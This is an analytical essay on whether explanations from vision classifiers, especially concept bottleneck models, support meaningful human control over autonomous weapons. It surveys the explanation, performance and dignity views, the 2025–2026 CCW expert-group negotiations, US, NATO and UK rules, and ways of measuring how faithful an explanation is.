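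Brand calls explanation a "necessary input" to control, but his premises don't support a claim that strong. An officer with a clear photograph of a vehicle and an intercepted radio message could justify an attack without knowing why a model had also flagged the vehicle. Baum and colleagues make the weaker claim that giving explanations to a human decision-maker is one good way of securing responsibility, and may in some contexts be the best or only way.

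### Why concepts suit the explanation view better than heat maps

Baum and colleagues distinguish *normative reasons*, the facts that favour a decision, from *motivating reasons*, the considerations that led to it, which may be mistaken or irrelevant. They use "motivating" loosely, without suggesting that software is aware of anything. An explanation should give the motivating reasons, including bad ones, because a user like Herbert has to be able to discover that they are bad.

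She can then work out whether she disagrees with the system about fact or about relation. A disagreement of fact is about what is there, while a disagreement of relation is about what the agreed facts count for, or how much.

A concept bottleneck model separates these two quite neatly. In the invented example of the army lorry, the concept "camouflage pattern" had a strength of 0.9 and a weight of 2.0. An operator who thinks the pattern is a tree's shadow disagrees about a fact and can dispute the 0.9. Another operator, who accepts that the lorry is camouflaged but knows that local farmers buy old army vehicles, disagrees about a relation and should dispute the 2.0. A heat map would have shown both operators a bright patch on the lorry, without showing which objection applied.

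Heat maps can fail even more badly. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program produced two remarkably similar heat maps for one picture of a dog. One marked the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky, and the other the evidence that it was a transverse flute. A list of concepts would probably have exposed the problem, since "fur" and "muzzle" are clearly not evidence of a flute.

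Baum and colleagues see some value in highlighting. They discuss LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs, and can highlight the important parts of an image. If LIME highlights a giraffe's neck, a person can infer that the long neck was the reason for the output. But the person has to supply that reason, which is much easier with a giraffe's neck than with the back of a lorry.

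Concept explanations have a gap too, because they may not show which role a fact played in a decision. Some facts cancel the force of another fact without themselves counting for or against the decision, and Baum and colleagues call these disablers. In one of their examples, hiring software assesses April, who got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree, and also as a reason against hiring her. If Herbert were told only that the software would have recommended her without the bribe, he could not tell which role the bribe had played.

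The contrastive explanations of Canizales and colleagues have the same limitation. They identify a concept whose erasure would change the label, but not whether that concept was evidence for the label or cancelled evidence against it. A bottleneck model that adds up weighted concepts does show which ones count for and against the label, but it cannot represent a disabler, because each concept contributes the same amount whatever else is in the picture. For example, a red cross on a camouflaged lorry should stop the camouflage from counting towards an attack. The model can only give the red cross a large negative weight, which enough other military features could outweigh.

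### Can anyone supply the reasons?

According to *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, satisfying the motives for demanding explanations of automated decisions requires something "difficult, if not impossible, to extract" from the systems. This is the most serious objection to the explanation view. Baum and colleagues name three ways it could be true: the system may have no reasoning process, it may have one that nobody can access, or people may be unable to understand the process even once they can access it.

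They reply that the reasons people give for their own actions also approximate something far more complicated, but are still useful. Developers could build a simpler system that gives roughly the same recommendations as the original on similar inputs, and then attribute reasons to the simpler system.

For targeting, this reply is not very reassuring. Two models can agree on almost every input and still rely on different features. If nearly every camouflaged lorry in the test images also has a canvas cover, a simple model that uses camouflage will match an original that uses canvas on those images, but the two will disagree about a civilian lorry with a canvas cover and no camouflage. The officer would then be in Herbert's position, but more confident. The fifth premise of the argument therefore holds only if the explanation is faithful to the original model.

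Another difficulty, which Baum and colleagues accept, is that there may be no time to hand over a decision with an explanation. They accept that fully automated cars might be acceptable for this reason if they were clearly safer than human drivers. They don't extend this to lethal autonomous weapons, because they consider the stakes too high to do without a directly responsible person. They are stricter here than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who allow control at a distance. Anyone who accepts Baum and colleagues' whole argument has reason to oppose such weapons, not just to ask for better displays.

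Armed forces have not settled how well commanders need to understand their AI systems. *Through a Glass, Darkly* describes how commitments to such understanding have come under strain in Ukraine and Gaza, partly because of off-the-shelf technology and partly because there are no clear guidelines on the level required.

### The performance view

Wood thinks the explanation view focuses on the wrong kind of knowledge. He says a soldier needs to know *when* a weapon will work and when it won't, and that knowing *why* may help her learn this but isn't essential. For instance, a soldier who knows that anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals can use one responsibly without an explanation of each shot, and many autonomous weapons now in service are about as simple. Opacity may be harmless in more complex systems too. Software that flies a fighter jet in close combat will almost certainly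 make some opaque decisions, but it is unlikely to hit the wrong kind of target.

Wood's argument about the remaining systems, which are opaque and could make serious mistakes, can be set out like this.

1. To use a weapon responsibly, a person must be able to predict when it will work and when it will fail, and act accordingly.
2. Extensive testing and long practice with the particular system can give her this ability, even if nobody can explain the system's outputs.
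3. Explanations add little to this ability during an attack. With a fully autonomous weapon there is nobody to read them. Where there is a supervisor, brief explanations leave out subtle factors and complete ones take too long to read.
4. Explanations may even reduce the ability, by persuading commanders that anyone with general training can operate any system that explains itself.
5. So armed forces should rely mainly on testing and on close teaming of people with particular systems, and use explanations mainly for design and troubleshooting.

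Wood illustrates the second premise with the combat assault dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with one for a long time can usually predict what it will do, including how it will misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general much better than the handler does and still be worse at predicting this one. Wood also uses the example of his own dog, which has at least six distinct ways of sniffing. He could write a guide to them for a stranger, but reading that the dog sniffs faster when it knows food is nearby would be of little use to someone who doesn't know how fast it normally sniffs.

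Wood also discusses the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. In his view, engineers could have made the ship's combat system explainable without fixing the problem, which was overconfidence, a poor interface and bad communication between units. The case shows that an explainable system can be part of a disaster, but it doesn't rule out that a good explanation on the screen would have made a difference.

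The Swedish defence research agency FOI reached a similar view when it surveyed the explanation techniques then available. It judged them useful mainly for finding bugs and called for more research on whether they help users, in a passage quoted by We Count, an online catalogue of AI research.

### How far prediction goes

Arthur Holland Michel's 2020 report for UNIDIR, *The Black Box, Unlocked*, makes prediction look harder. He imagines a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is exceptionally reliable, its operators cannot know what it will do, because they don't know what it will find. Holland Michel's position does not fully match the performance view. He examines both predictability and understandability, and considers what is appropriate at every stage of a system's life, according to *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the report.

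Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels. What matters is whether people can predict what the system will do in a given situation.

This is a fair reply, but it assumes that people can recognise which situations the system treats as alike. Someone who had watched the husky-and-wolf classifier label a thousand photographs would have predicted its answers well until the first photograph of a husky in snow. An explanation that identified snow as the cue could have improved her predictions, so on Wood's own terms explanations may have a place in training handlers. The comparison with dogs also fails when developers retrain a model, because its handler may then be working with a system that behaves differently under the same name.

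Wood also makes three favourable assumptions: that armed forces act in good faith, that they set their software to err towards missing real targets rather than selecting false ones, and that the software does not keep learning in the field. If any of these did not hold for a force, it would need a different argument.

### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, shares Wood's doubts about a general demand for explainable AI but draws a very different conclusion about weapons. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on what kind of thing made the decision. His daughter owes an explanation for hitting her brother, but not for suddenly starting to dance. He also sees no need for explanations from software that detects signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. The software recognised 93% of cases,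 against 73% for human operators, and a caller is no worse off if it misses one.

Robbins counts weapons targeting among the decisions that require explanations, and he advises keeping opaque machine learning out of such decisions. Better explanations would not change his advice, because of what he calls a catch-22. A person can check an explanation only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But if people know those considerations, programmers can write them into ordinary software, and machine learning is unnecessary.

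The catch applies more to loans than to images, because a bank can write a rule about income and debt. An officer may know that a launch tube is a good reason to suspect a missile launcher, but no programmer can write a satisfactory rule for finding launch tubes in pixels. A concept bottleneck model splits the task into two parts. The first, g, finds the concepts and has to learn from examples. The second, f, draws a conclusion from those concepts, and a person could write it by hand.

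The same problem applies to the concepts themselves. The model outputs "launch tube: 0.9" without giving a reason. The operator can check the marked region herself if the image is clear, but if it is too blurred, she has to rely on how well the model has recognised launch tubes in tests. Concept-level explanations therefore don't remove the need for performance testing, and someone who holds the explanation view has to accept much of the performance view too.

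### Accuracy and outcomes

Outside the military, defenders of the performance view often appeal to accuracy. Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that the ethicist Alex London argues that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that insisting on explanations can harm patients when it reduces accuracy. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a stricter version, in which a reliable system must also use indicators that experts recognise as relevant. Software that predicted criminality from faces would fail that test even if its predictions were accurate.

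Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, and replies that accurate software doesn't guarantee good ones. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a model that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the model, they stuck to their own answer 72% of the time. People can instead rely too heavily on a model. When Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI help in assessing job candidates, those with the more accurate system did worse overall because they made less effort. Mistakes are also harder to correct if nobody knows what caused them.

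Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results are enough if the system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons and could later apply the same logic with disastrous consequences. He also points out that people can usually identify a human decision-maker's error and learn from it, but may not be able to do the same with an AI system's error.

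Someone who holds the performance view has a reasonable answer to Buijsman, because Wood never claimed that accuracy was enough, and training people with a particular system is meant to prevent exactly these failures. Buijsman also concedes that current explanation methods have mostly failed to improve people's reliance on AI, although a few explanations designed to make checking easier have done so. So neither side has a proven remedy. Boothby's question is harder to answer, because practice with a system can't reveal that it relies on a bad reason if its answers have all been correct so far.

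Buijsman proposes changing what the software does. He thinks people must be able to explain the final decision, but they can do this without explaining the model if its output is not the proposed decision. In one of his examples, a system for diagnosing sepsis suggests further tests instead of a diagnosis. Doctors order the tests and use the results to explain their diagnosis. In another, an insurer's software can approve claims automatically but cannot reject them, and an employee examines every doubtful claim without the software's help.

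Both designs have possible military counterparts. Software could suggest where to point a camera next, leaving analysts to identify the object from the new images. Or it could remove objects from a target list but not add any. Either might improve human control more than an explanation would, though the first requires time to collect more images, and the second requires someone else to find the targets.

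### The dignity view

Campaigners against autonomous weapons make arguments about safety and about dignity, which explanations affect differently. On safety, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* that civilians would be "dangerously exposed" if states failed to act at a treaty conference that November. Better technology could in principle weaken this kind of argument, but it does not affect the argument about dignity.

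In an influential 2012 version of this argument, the philosopher Peter Asaro held that nobody can legitimately give an automated process the authority to start using lethal force, because a person has a duty to make a considered and informed decision before taking a life. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition that Human Rights Watch helped found, uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for reducing people to data that machines process and act on. The reasoning can be put in four steps.

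1. Killing a person can be legitimate only if someone who understands what a human life is worth has weighed the reasons and decided.
2. A classifier compares sensor data with patterns. However accurate it is, it does not weigh anything in this sense.
3. An explanation describes that comparison in more detail, but does not turn it into a considered decision.
4. So when a machine's classification settles that a person will die, no explanation can make the killing legitimate.

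A concept explanation can make the objection more vivid. Suppose a weapon selects a man as a target and its software lists "adult", "long object in both hands" and "near military vehicle", with an outline around each. Someone who holds the explanation view would want to check whether the long object was a rifle or a rake. Someone who holds the dignity view would see the list as an accurate record of a person being reduced to three features, even if the object was a rifle.

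Wood objects that many missile-defence systems can shoot down aircraft with people on board without a human deciding on the particular engagement, yet critics of autonomous weapons usually do not object to them. He infers that the critics' fundamental objection cannot be to killing or to delegating the decision to kill, and suggests that they accept these systems because they are defensive.

Critics could reply that these systems target objects, so although the crew die, no machine has classified them as people to be killed. This distinction helps explain why campaigners concentrate on weapons that target people directly. It is less convincing as a justification, because the first premise is about killing a person, and the pilot dies without anyone having weighed his life in particular.

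The first premise also needs some limits, or it would condemn much of ordinary warfare. An artillery officer who orders fire on a trench hasn't considered each soldier in it, but she has at least considered the people in that place at that time. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea has done nearly as much. But a weapon that searches a city for a week may kill people whose presence nobody had considered. Limited in this way, the dignity view gives reasons to restrict where and for how long a weapon operates, as well as what it may target.

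This position gives weaker grounds for objecting to decision support, where a person does decide. Its holders can welcome an explanation that helps her decide, but have reason to worry about one that replaces her judgement. An officer who has confirmed the tracks, the turret and the gun barrel may feel she has finished checking before she has asked who is in the house next door.

### The ICRC's combination

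The ICRC draws on all three views. Since 2021 it has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which agrees with the dignity view, and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends human supervision and limits on the types of target and the area, duration and situations of use. The performance view favours measures of this sort. In its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

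The ICRC calls for an explanation of a weapon's *effects*. A commander who doesn't know which features a weapon's classifier uses might still be able to explain that the weapon will strike any large, hot, moving vehicle inside a certain square. For a simple weapon, good testing could provide that explanation. But if the classifier had learned to respond to snow, nobody could properly explain the weapon's effects without knowing something about the features.

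### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about what control requires. If law and policy require only that people can foresee a weapon's effects, concept explanations are one optional tool among several. They matter much more if the person approving an attack must know why the system identified each target.

The explanation view also depends on explanations being faithful. If the model did not use the concepts named, the operator gets a false account of what she is approving. Such errors would matter less to supporters of the performance view, although engineers looking for faults need true explanations too. The performance view depends on behavior in the field, because testing and practice make a system predictable only if it behaves among smoke, mud and decoys much as it did in trials.

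The positions also differ on whether legal categories correspond to anything visible. An image may show a gun barrel, but whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities can depend on facts outside the picture. The more the judgement required by law depends on such facts, the less even a faithful explanation contributes to it, and the stronger the case for insisting that people make it.

Operators' behaviour matters to every position in the dispute. Baum and colleagues' argument depends on operators using explanations to resolve disagreements, while Wood expects explanations to create false confidence. Experiments can test both claims. The positions are closest on review before use and records afterwards, when there is more time to read an explanation. Wood recommends explanations for design and for working out what went wrong, so the dispute there is mainly about whether they are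 good enough for those purposes.

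## What states and armed forces require

For more than ten years, governments have been trying to agree on what people must know and do when a weapon selects its own targets. Most of this work takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols restricting particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its parties (now 128) asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate the elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems, a term that leaves open whether the result would be a treaty. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block proposed wording.

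The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he kept revising. None of its versions was binding, but comparing them shows which demands every state could accept.

### The text of December 2025

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains several provisions that bear on explanations. One prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Another calls for states to ensure that the people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. A human should assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. States should also provide "understandable"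 human-machine interfaces and train personnel in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do.

The December text does not use the words "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" or "traceable". It requires people to know about the weapon's effects, capabilities and limitations, but not the reason for any particular output. The provision on interfaces doesn't change this much, because a screen with a rectangle, the words "missile launcher" and the number 0.87 is easy to understand but doesn't show the operator the reason for the label. The text is therefore closer to the performance view than to the explanation view, though a state could use explanations as one way of complying.

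Under the provision on stopping a weapon, states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A drone that destroys itself after twenty minutes would therefore comply even if nobody could deactivate it before then.

### Four words return

Earlier drafts had contained some of the missing words. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that observers at an online consultation in January pointed out the loss of the language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The Stop Killer Robots coalition delivered two statements to the group on the same day in March. *Box IV* (2026) called for all four terms to return. *Statement on Box V* (2026) called users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of meaningful human control, and welcomed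 the measures on interfaces and training because they contribute to it. Wood wants soldiers to have roughly this kind of understanding, so the campaigners' position and the performance view are close on this point.

In den Bosch restored the terms over the summer. According to Ireland, his rolling text of 5 June recognised the need for predictability, reliability and traceability. He then turned the text into a draft final report, which was circulated on 7 July, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. Paragraph 39(c) of that draft required all four qualities, as the ICRC (2026) confirmed in its working paper for the final session.

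Delegations complained that nobody had settled what "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable" meant. In ordinary usage, a system is predictable if people can foresee what it will do, reliable if it keeps doing what it should, and explainable if someone can give the reasons for its outputs. A classifier that labels every husky in the snow a wolf is predictable to anyone who knows it relies on snow, but it is not reliable. The meaning of "traceable" was disputed.

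### The argument over paragraph 40(c)

By the final session, which began on 31 August, the paragraph had become 40(c). Delegations argued about it on 2 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an unofficial transcript of that debate generated by speech-recognition software, so individual words may be wrong even where the positions are clear. Judging by the delegates' comments, the paragraph's first sentence dealt with predictability and reliability, and the second with whether the system was predictable, explainable and traceable.

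Spain called these qualities cornerstones of compliance with IHL. Mexico thought they laid the foundations for meaningful human control and accountability. Ukraine defended the part about predictability and reliability as common sense, because any responsible user of a weapon would want both. Peru wanted to keep predictability and reliability and to mention the traceability and explainability "of the effects". This wording matters because people can often explain a weapon's effects without explaining its classifier.

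Other delegations objected that the terms had no agreed meaning in IHL. Several, including the United Arab Emirates, asked what standard of predictability and reliability the paragraph would impose. This is a reasonable question for a defence ministry, because no weapon is perfectly predictable and a state that accepted an unqualified requirement could be accused of violating it whenever a weapon behaved unexpectedly.

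As a compromise, Australia supported adding a qualifier such as "adequately". Its delegate said a system needed to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with IHL. France had made a similar proposal, and Singapore and Japan supported it.

Adding "adequately" would have weakened the requirement, but Australia's reasoning also gave the requirement a purpose. An explanation would be adequate if it helped a person make the judgement that the law requires, however crude its presentation. Even a polished list of concepts would fail if it left operators no better at judging targets. But each state would presumably decide for itself what was adequate, and one might decide that a label and a score were enough.

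### What "traceable" means

The United Kingdom also asked for a qualifier, "sufficiently", but its main concern was the word "traceable". Its delegate said that people generally use the term for being able to establish afterwards what happened over an AI system's life cycle, where its data came from ("data lineage") and what "decision logic" led to an output, rather than for tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Since this usual meaning is closely related to explainability, she suggested that the text would be clearer if it referred only to explainability.

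Most technical and military documents support the British reading, in which traceability is distinct from the philosophers' condition of tracing. Even a perfect reconstruction of how a model came to label a lorry "missile launcher" may leave open who, if anyone, was to blame for the strike.

The proposal to fold traceability into explainability is less convincing. An investigator looking into that strike would need to know which version of the model was running and what engineers had changed since its last test (the life cycle), which images they trained it on and who labelled them (the data lineage), and what in this particular image produced the label (the decision logic). A concept explanation addresses only the third. A text that required only explainability would also permit an explanation that appeared on the operator's screen, disappeared a second later and left no record.

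In another respect, the British proposal was the most demanding for explanations. The United Kingdom wanted the second sentence of the paragraph to focus on making a system's performance, behaviour and *outputs* explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. A general description of what a weapon tends to strike can explain its effects, but explaining a system's outputs requires dealing with individual classifications, which is the purpose of a region-grounded concept explanation.

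### The proposal to keep logs

A delegate speaking for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) rejected the claim that the four ideas were unrelated to existing law. IHL does not mention predictability as a separate requirement, but an attacker who has to weigh expected civilian harm and take precautions must be able to foresee what the attack will do. The delegate accepted that the terms were unclear, however, and proposed getting around the disagreement by writing their substance into other paragraphs instead of collecting them as labels in one.

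Existing provisions already covered much of this. The prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate covered predictability. Provisions on testing, stable performance and biased data covered reliability. Two paragraphs on understanding the weapon's use, effects, capabilities and limitations covered explainability. Traceability was the least developed of the four, and the two institutes suggested adding a sentence to the paragraph on internal investigations saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, good enough to let them "recount and review" how the weapon functioned.

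This was probably the most practical suggestion of the debate, because officials can check whether a log exists but may never agree on whether a neural network is explainable. A log would also help both supporters of the performance view, who need records to find out how often a system fails, and supporters of the explanation view, who need them to check whether the reasons on the screen were the real ones.

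The approach had a weakness, which soon became apparent. Spreading an idea across several paragraphs preserves it only if those paragraphs survive.

### What survived

On the morning of 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised report. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, he had kept the disputed terminology because it was so important to many delegations, and had added wording to clarify what each concept required. But he had cut the paragraph on investigations to its essence so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters, which left little room for a sentence about logs.

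He had also slightly changed the sentence that introduces the paragraph on understanding. In the December version, states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. In den Bosch thought actual understanding was difficult to ensure, so the new version required only that people be able to understand them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar allowance in their tracing condition, but only for a particular person who helps design or use the system. Providing a manual might meet the weaker requirement, even if nobody reads it.

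The final report, which the group adopted by consensus late on 4 September, no longer contained the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in another machine-made transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), Cuba regretted their deletion. Norway, though far more positive about the report, listed all four as missing, and Brazil, Ireland and Mexico each regretted the loss of some of them. When in den Bosch presented the report at that meeting, he mentioned none of the four. He said the measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "can be understood".

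The December text did not contain predictability, reliability or traceability, although Brazil's delegate said that every earlier version had included them. Austria's complaint fits the documents better. Austria said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

Other provisions left out of the final text affect what people can know about a weapon. The ICRC said the text omitted a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons despite broad support for it, and Brazil made a similar complaint. Norway said that requirements for a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets were also removed. France listed legal reviews of modified systems, the technical details of testing and the practical side of accountability among the unfinished work.

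States agreed that control and human judgement are needed to uphold the law, and on some measures to support them. They also agreed on the need to reduce bias and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The United States considered the paragraphs on control and human judgement a critical advance, but some states think they conceded little. Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that in its understanding these references create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. The ICRC criticised the report for recalling general rules without giving the people who develop and use these weapons the specific guidance they need.

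### Which systems the report covers

All these provisions apply to autonomous weapons but not to decision-support systems, even though those are the systems where an explanation is most likely to reach someone in time.

The boundary is blurred, however. The test in the adopted definition, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is whether a combination of weapons and technological components "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operating it. In den Bosch stated on the record that neither the system's purpose nor its primary function matters. On that reading, the definition would presumably cover the Patriot air-defence system, which has an "auto-fire" mode, even when its crew fires every missile manually.

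Aurel Sari, the international lawyer who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, thinks the definition could extend further. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, the part that identifies a target may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the definition might include components merely because they are able to contribute. A vision model normally used to advise analysts could then count as part of an autonomous weapon system because its output can also be sent to a weapon. Sari doubts that states intended the definition to extend this far.

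In den Bosch's other clarification, which centers on classification, distinguishes between attack planners choosing a specific set of targets, such as a particular formation of vehicles, and giving the weapon a category. A weapon told to attack "missile launchers", which then works out for itself which objects are missile launchers, remains within the definition. The group thus treated the step from a category to an individual object as one that a person or a machine may perform. A vision model carries out this step.

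### Two more years

The group asked the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, due to meet from 16 to 20 November, to endorse the elements and decide the next steps. Many states wanted it to open negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the responsible committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

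States at the conference did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol. The expert group will instead continue drafting until 2028, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reported. States left it to the group to recommend whether its text should be legally binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) noted that most states wanted a binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Russia had already told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

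The four terms could return, since their supporters have two more years to argue for them. Until then, no agreement reached in Geneva obliges a state to make a targeting system explainable or to log what the system did. Such obligations come from existing law, to the extent that it implies them, and from armed forces' own rules.

### American, NATO and British rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced on 25 January 2023. The directive still asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The autonomous weapons it covers include those that a human supervisor can override, according to the Pentagon definition quoted by the Future of Life Institute.

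The directive also covers *semi-autonomous* weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected but may use software to find, identify and suggest those targets. It therefore applies to much decision-support software that the Geneva text leaves out, as long as the software is part of a weapon system.

Several of the directive's requirements are more concrete than anything the GGE adopted. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or request further input from the operator. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Designers must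 also use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, to a degree that suits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Those personnel could be engineers at a test range, so the directive does not guarantee operators an explanation for each target.

"Traceable" is one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. It requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, through auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The principle overlaps with the British reading in Geneva on life cycle and data lineage, but it is much vaguer about decision logic. A contractor could document every training image and test result and still be unable to explain why the model classified a particular lorry as a missile launcher.

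NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. Under the principle of "explainability and traceability", AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, partly through review and validation by the alliance or its members. The principle of "governability" concerns the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended.

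In the United Kingdom, the Ministry of Defence published its own AI principles in 2022. JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI, sets out how defence staff should put them into practice. The principle called "understanding" is the most relevant to explanations. It requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems *and their outputs*, and designers to make ways to do this an explicit part of the system. This is consistent with what the British delegate later asked for in Geneva. The principle applies to defence AI in general, so it also covers an analyst who uses a vision model only to sort drone footage.

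All three sets of rules rely heavily on "appropriate" or "appropriately", which serve the same purpose as Australia's "adequately". Some flexibility is sensible, since a ship's defensive gun and a model that searches a city for vehicles need very different amounts of explanation. But the armed force that wants the system also decides how much explanation is appropriate, and a government can rewrite its own policy. The American directive allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review required for some autonomous weapons if there is an urgent military need.

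### Five tests

These documents differ in wording and legal force, but the same five demands recur in them. Each demand can be used to test whether a concept explanation would contribute anything.

| Test | What has to be true | Where the demand appears |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Before use, the people responsible can foresee what the system will strike and in what conditions it is likely to fail | December text on anticipated effects; US directive on realistic testing |
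| Judgement | The person who makes the legal assessment has information that helps her get it right | December text on human legal assessment and interfaces; Australia's case for "adequately"; British principle of understanding |
| Intervention | Someone can stop or correct the system in time to prevent the harm | December text on deactivation; US directive; NATO's governability |
| Reconstruction | Investigators can later establish how developers built the system, how it reached an output, and what people saw and decided | July draft on traceability; Utrecht and APILS on logs; NATO's traceability |
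| Answerability | An identifiable person had enough understanding and authority to answer fairly for the result | December text and final report on responsibility that nobody can transfer to a machine |

Under the anticipation test, a drone's users should know roughly how it will respond to a kind of situation, such as encountering a lorry with a canvas cover, even though they cannot predict exactly which vehicles it will encounter. An explanation of a single past output helps only if it reveals a pattern that will recur.

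An explanation passes the judgement test only if it improves the decision. Feeling surer about an attack after reading "tracks, turret, gun barrel" doesn't help an officer who was already right, and it does harm if the vehicle is a museum tank on a trailer. The information must also be relevant to what the law requires her to judge, including the danger to people nearby. With an autonomous weapon, she needs that information before she activates it.

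The intervention test used here is stricter than the one in the December text. A self-destruct timer does not satisfy it, because the timer limits how long a mistake can last but does not let anyone correct it. To stop an attack, a supervisor needs time, authority and a working control. An explanation provides none of these, but it may give the supervisor a reason to intervene.

Reconstruction covers all three parts of the British reading, as well as the human side of the decision. A record of the model's concepts would be of limited use to an investigator who could not find out whether the officer had seen them.

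A name on the order is not enough to meet the answerability test, for the reasons Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave. Explanations could even make it easier to blame the wrong person. Suppose the screen listed "canvas cover" as the main reason for the label and the officer had three seconds to approve the strike. A lawyer could later argue that the screen had shown the officer everything she needed to reject the strike, although she'd had no real chance to read the list, let alone check it against the image.

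## Whether the named concepts are what the model used

An explanation can describe a vehicle correctly and still be wrong about why the model labeled it as it did. Suppose software labels a vehicle "missile launcher" and outlines a launch tube. The operator sees the tube and finds the explanation convincing. She has confirmed that the tube is there, but not that it affected the label. The model may have responded to the gravel under the wheels, because most launchers in its training images stood on gravel.

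An explanation is plausible if it fits what a person sees and expects, and faithful if it fits what happened inside the model. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something, such as a concept, part of the image or the model itself, and observe the effect, because nobody can judge faithfulness by looking at the picture.

### Ways to measure faithfulness

*FACE* (2025) uses two common measures. For *concept deletion*, software ranks the concepts by their supposed importance, removes them from the model's activations one at a time in that order, and records the model's accuracy after each removal. If the ranking is right, accuracy drops sharply at the start, which leaves a large area above the accuracy curve. *Concept insertion* starts from blank activations and adds the concepts back, and accuracy should recover quickly if the ranking is right.

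A fall in accuracy after a concept is removed is weak evidence by itself that the model used that concept, since removing almost anything can damage a model. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) therefore compares removing the top concepts with removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts that also counted towards the answer. Canizales and colleagues note that erasing one concept may in practice change the strength of others, so some of the damage may come from a concept that nobody intended to change.

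*Completeness* is the share of the output that the concepts reproduce. One way to estimate it is to fit a simple predictor that receives only the concept values, and then calculate

completeness = 1 − Var(s − ŝ) / Var(s)

where s is the model's score for each test image and ŝ is the score predicted from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses a related definition for the task instead of the model. A set of concepts C is complete if I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the image X says almost nothing more about the correct label Y to someone who already knows the concepts.

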